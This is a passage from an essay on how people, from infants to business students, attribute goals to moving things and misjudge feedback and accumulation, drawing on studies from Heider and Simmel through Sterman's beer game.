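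Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people and asked them questions such as why the triangles fought. All but one described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive" or "bully", and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection. Since the questions already implied people and a fight, these answers are weaker evidence of spontaneous attribution than the first group's stories, but they help to show which movements matter. Heider and Simmel suggested that the large triangle seemed to win because it hit more often and the small one ended up motionless against a wall.

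They showed the film backwards to another 44 students. All but two again saw human actions, but the stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner whom the disc has come to kill. The positions on the screen were the same as before, only in reverse order. A chase run backwards looks like a chase in which the pursuer and the pursued have swapped places, so the goal that people see depends on what each movement leads to.

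None of these shapes had a goal, even in the loosest cybernetic sense, because they were pieces of cardboard that somebody moved. The students also attributed much more than goals to them, such as fear, jealousy and stupidity. The film is good evidence that people readily see goals in moving things, but it is not evidence that they are right.

Many later researchers reused the same black-and-white film, as *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out, so some of their results may depend on its particular plot. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) reports that people tend to see interactions as social even in unlikely settings, but do not always agree on which ones are. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features influence these judgements, and that each person responds to them in their own stable way. Seeing an interaction as social is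 not quite the same as seeing a goal, but these findings may well apply to seeing goals too.

### Infants and the jumping circle

The students had spent about twenty years watching people and hearing stories. Psychologists studied infants to find out how much of this experience someone needs to attribute goals. They used *habituation*, in which infants gradually lose interest in a repeated scene and look longer when something unexpected happens.

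*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports a study of this kind that used a simple animation. A small circle repeatedly reached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. In one test the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the familiar jump, whereas an infant who noticed only the movement should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new. *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) reports that 9-month-olds did the same in this series of studies, but 6-month-olds did not.

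Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes a control version in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the circle jumped without clearing an obstacle. Infants who had watched this version did not look longer at the jump in the later test. They seem to have expected a straight path only when the jump had previously served a purpose.

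The experiment is James's test in reverse, since the experimenters took an obstacle away instead of adding one.

Infants can also attribute a goal they have never seen reached. In another animation that Csibra describes, a large ball follows a small one, detours around a gap too narrow for it, and never catches up. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still made the detour. When they showed the small ball stopping, infants looked longer if the large ball went past it. The infants apparently expected a catch, although none had occurred and the balls' movements could be described without mentioning one.

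Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, tested younger infants with a human hand. A person repeatedly reached for one of two toys, and then the toys changed places. Infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when she reached to the same place for the other toy than when she reached to a new place for the same toy. Young infants did not show this difference with a rod or a mechanical claw. But in 2005 Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon found a similar result in 5-month-olds with a box that moved by itself, so a human hand is not essential.

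Csibra objects that infants in Woodward's experiment may merely have connected the hand with the toy, without thinking that the hand moved *in order to* get it. The jumping circle is better evidence on this point, because the infants in that experiment had to take the obstacle into account.

At 3 months, before they can reach for objects themselves, infants show no preference in Woodward's test. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, confirmed this with 20 infants, using a bear and a ball that changed colour when a woman touched one of them. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked for an average of 22.00 seconds when she reached for the new toy and 22.02 seconds when she reached to the new place. Other researchers had taken such results to mean that infants understand reaching only after they have done it.

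Woo and colleagues suspected that the test was ambiguous. If the bear is always on the left, reaching for the bear and reaching to the left are the same movement, and an investigator using Powers's test for the controlled variable couldn't tell them apart either. So they showed other infants a person who reached either for the same toy wherever it was, or to the same place whatever was there. The 3-month-olds learned to expect the toy in the first case and the place in the second. They made no such inference when the person's movements were passive. The five experiments included only 117 infants in total, but they count against the view that we first discover goals in our own actions.

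### Goals without beliefs

In 1995 Gergely and his colleagues said that 12-month-olds could take Dennett's "intentional stance", which involves attributing beliefs and desires. Two of them later offered a simpler account of the same looking times in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998). They proposed that infants take a *teleological stance*, connecting an action with the state it leads to and the physical circumstances. The action makes sense to infants if it is the most efficient way available to reach that state. An infant can therefore expect the small circle to go straight to the large one without supposing that it wants to get there or believes that rectangles are solid.

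An outcome explains an action in this way by justifying it. The infant doesn't need a view about what started the causal circle, so it doesn't have to suppose that a future event caused the action. The puzzle of backward causation arises only when someone treats the justification as a cause.

Circumstances alone are not always enough to explain an action. Suppose Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to another box. When Sally comes back for her marble, she opens the first box. This is pointless given where the marble is, but it makes sense if we assume she believes the marble has not moved. Psychologists use this story as a test, and young children tend to say that Sally will look where the marble is now. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children add beliefs and desires to the teleological stance to deal with such cases, much as mathematicians added imaginary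 numbers so that every number would have a square root. Adults can still explain actions without mentioning beliefs when everybody knows the facts.

Csibra and Gergely admit they cannot rule out that infants attribute a desire to the circle, since infants would also expect a circle that wanted to reach the other one to go straight there. They propose testing autistic children, who often have difficulty with stories like Sally's. If the teleological stance does not depend on attributing mental states, these children should understand the jumping circle as well as other children do.

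A related experiment has proved harder to interpret. Gergely and colleagues had a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 75 per cent of 14-month-olds copied her if her hands had been free, but only 27 per cent if she had been using them to hold a blanket round her shoulders. The researchers argued that infants who had seen her hands free inferred that she must have had a reason for using her head. But every infant also touched the lamp by hand, and most of those who used their heads had already lit it that way, so they did not need to use their heads to light it.

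In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012), Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues changed how eye-catching the surroundings were and found the opposite of what the rational account predicts. They think the blanket may have distracted the infants. This weakens the evidence from copying but not the evidence from the jumping circle, where infants did not have to copy anything.

If Csibra and Gergely are right, common sense begins with a notion of goals that doesn't require anyone to want them, which brings it closer to cybernetics than Castelfranchi suggests. The goal an infant attributes to behaviour resembles the "final condition" of the 1943 paper, a state of the world that the behaviour reaches, more than Powers's reference value, which is a signal inside the organism. Efficiency is also different from feedback. A falling stone takes the shortest path to the ground without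 correcting its course, while a badly adjusted autopilot constantly corrects its course and still weaves from side to side.

### Everyday psychology as a set of axioms

Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, express adults' ideas about goals in formal logic, so that a computer could reason with them. They say they are interested in "the way people think they think", whether or not it is accurate. Their central rule is that if a person has a goal and believes that something else would bring it about, she will normally make that a goal too. Someone who wants the light on and knows what the switch does will want to flip the switch. The rule includes "normally" because a person may have several ways to reach a goal and has to choose among them.

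They define trying to do something as taking a step because it is a step towards doing that thing. A student who studies because it will help her pass a course is trying to pass. If she gets zero in the final exam but the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest, she has passed by luck and has not succeeded. A man who drives to a shop without knowing that a friend is shopping there is not trying to meet her. The looser 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour cannot easily distinguish such cases.

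Hobbs and Gordon also note that people monitor how their plans are going and change them when things turn out differently than expected. That is a fair everyday description of negative feedback. But the paper's axioms concern means and ends, and none describes comparing what a person expected with what happened.

People sometimes talk as if trees, volcanoes and hurricanes had goals. Hobbs and Gordon deal with this by imagining a hypothetical agent who would want what the thing normally does, such as a volcano's eruption. In their system, a goal is something an agent wants, and a volcano has one only figuratively. This supports Castelfranchi better than the infant studies do. The evidence may differ because Hobbs and Gordon started from language and from people's descriptions of their own strategies, which infants cannot give.

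### Why attributing goals works so often

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, ask why goals are useful for predicting so many different things. They imagine a scientist who knows physics but no everyday psychology, studying a small blob on a laboratory floor. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and, within 5 seconds, drops out of one of two chutes 10 centimetres apart. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob is directly under that chute by the time the ball drops. The scientist has also found that the blob never exceeds a certain speed.

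Suppose the blob's top speed is 2 centimetres a second and the ball will drop from the left-hand chute. The scientist wants to know where the blob will be after 3 seconds. If the blob will be under that chute at 5 seconds, it can be at most 4 centimetres away at 3 seconds. The midpoint between the chutes is 5 centimetres away, so the blob must already be left of it. She has worked out an earlier event from a later one without knowing how the blob moves. The later event does not act on the earlier one, because she expects it only from what happened in past trials.

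The method tolerates some unreliability. Suppose that 50 of 100 trials start with settings that send the ball left 99 per cent of the time, and that the blob ends up with the ball in 90 of the 100. In those 50 trials, the blob can miss the ball in at most 10, and the ball will fail to go left in no more than 1. The blob therefore goes left in at least 39 of the 50, or 78 per cent.

McGregor and Chrisley compare this reasoning with Aristotle's final cause and call it, too, a teleological stance. It is useful when the end is easier to describe than the events that lead to it. If the ball dropped on the left whenever somebody released it to the left, the scientist could predict the blob from the release without mentioning where the ball lands. On a rugged slope, the settings that send the ball left form a long list with no obvious pattern, and "it goes where the ball will fall" is a much shorter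 description.

Sometimes the scientist also needs something like a belief. Suppose the slope is inside a lead-lined box, and after the box closes she switches on a magnet that diverts the ball from the left-hand chute to the right. If none of this affects the blob, it will go left as usual and miss the ball. She can predict the mistake by asking what would have worked in an ordinary trial. That imagined trial serves as a false belief, as the marble's old hiding place does in the story of Sally.

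A system doesn't need anything like a brain for this reasoning to work, which helps to explain why goals are useful for predicting such different things. The reasoning also works for too many things to tell us which of them have goals. McGregor and Chrisley point out that anyone can predict that a rock will cross a line halfway down a hill because it is going to end up at the bottom. We can predict the marble in a bowl in the same way. McGregor and Chrisley do not claim that being predictable in this way gives a system beliefs or goals.

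Feedback is one common reason why an end is easier to predict than the steps towards it. In a house with a working thermostat set to 20 °C, the temperature this evening will be close to 20, but nobody can say exactly when the heater will come on, because that depends on things like whether someone opens a window. People can rely on the temperature without knowing what keeps it steady.

### The dial as a valve

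In 1986 the American anthropologist Willett Kempton published a study of how householders thought their heating worked. Some had roughly the engineer's view, that the thermostat senses the temperature and turns the furnace on and off. Others thought the dial worked like a tap or accelerator pedal, with more heat coming out the further it was turned. Kempton called this the *valve theory* and estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held it.

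The valve theory is wrong about a furnace that can only be on or off. If a room is at 15 degrees and someone wants it at 20, turning the dial to 28 won't warm it any faster, and the room will then become too hot. The theory is right about heating systems with proportional control, where a higher setting produces more heat because it increases the error. Kempton also noticed that the theory leads people to conclude, correctly, that turning the dial down at night saves fuel. Some people who understood the switch wrongly thought that reheating the house in the morning would use up whatever they had saved.

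Someone who holds the valve theory doesn't think of the thermostat as having a reference value. She turns the dial up when she feels cold and down when she feels hot, so she does the comparing herself. She and the furnace form a feedback loop, although she would not describe it that way. Similarly, cyclists continuously correct their balance, but few could explain how.

### Bathtubs, shops and beer

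Even people who know that a system has a feedback loop may misjudge what it will do. In 2000 Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman reported giving short written problems to students at MIT's business school. One problem showed how fast water was flowing into and out of a bath and asked students to graph the amount of water in it. They scored about three-quarters of the marks on average when the inflow changed in steps, but only about half when it rose and fell gradually.

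Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman later used a graph of people entering and leaving a shop. Over 90 per cent of their MIT students could say when most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the shop was fullest. A shop is fullest when departures overtake arrivals, but many students chose the moment when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. If 10 people enter and 6 leave in one minute, and 8 enter and 7 leave in the next, the shop is still filling in the second minute, but more slowly.

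Students made similar mistakes about the climate. In a study published in 2007, Sterman and Booth Sweeney asked 212 graduate students to sketch what would have to happen to emissions for the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to level off. 84 per cent drew something impossible, typically with more of the gas still entering the air than leaving it.

These problems involve no feedback, because the amount of water in the bath does not affect the flow from the tap. The students were misjudging *accumulation*, which is only one part of most feedback loops but an important one, because a room's temperature and a ship's heading both accumulate the effects of earlier corrections.

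Sterman's experiments with the "beer game", published in 1989, included both a loop and a delay. Each player runs one stage of a supply chain, such as the wholesaler, and orders beer that takes several weeks to arrive. Customers' demand rises once and then stays constant. Stocks run low, so players order more, and when nothing has come after a week or two they order more again, until eventually all of it arrives. Orders swung up and down for months of simulated time, and the teams' costs averaged about ten times what they would have been with a good ordering rule.

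Sterman found that players paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. The helmsman who acts on an old compass reading makes the same mistake. Afterwards, many players blamed the customers, whose demand they imagined had gone up and down. They attributed the oscillation to a cause outside their feedback loop, when the loop itself had produced it.

These results show that people can work within a feedback loop without understanding how loops behave, even if they know a good deal of mathematics. They do not show that people cannot cope with feedback, since the players had one attempt at an unfamiliar task. Most people learn to manage a shower that responds slowly after scalding themselves once or twice.

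### One-way explanations

Some evidence suggests that people seldom think of two-way causes without prompting. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleagues drew diagrams of the causal claims that policymakers made in meetings and documents, and found hardly any loops. In 1997 the British psychologist David Green reported that when he asked people to explain why the numbers of two animal species rose and fell over the years, few suggested that each species affected the other. Booth Sweeney and Sterman found a similar preference for one-way explanations when they interviewed schoolchildren and teachers.

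People may understand more about feedback than they mention, since the usual answer to a "why" question seems to be a single cause. Most people would also agree that in a quarrel each remark provokes the next, and "vicious circle" is an ordinary phrase. A vicious circle is positive feedback, which is easy to notice because things keep getting worse. Negative feedback is easier to overlook because when it works well, for example by keeping a room at 20 degrees, nothing seems to need explaining.

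Castelfranchi is therefore only partly right. Infants apparently understand goals that don't depend on anyone wanting them, and adults attribute goals to pieces of cardboard. But people rarely think of the feedback loop on their own, and seeing the goal may even make them less likely to look for the loop. Someone who thinks the frog swims downwards because it is trying to get out of the jar can already predict what it will do next, and has little reason to ask how it does it.
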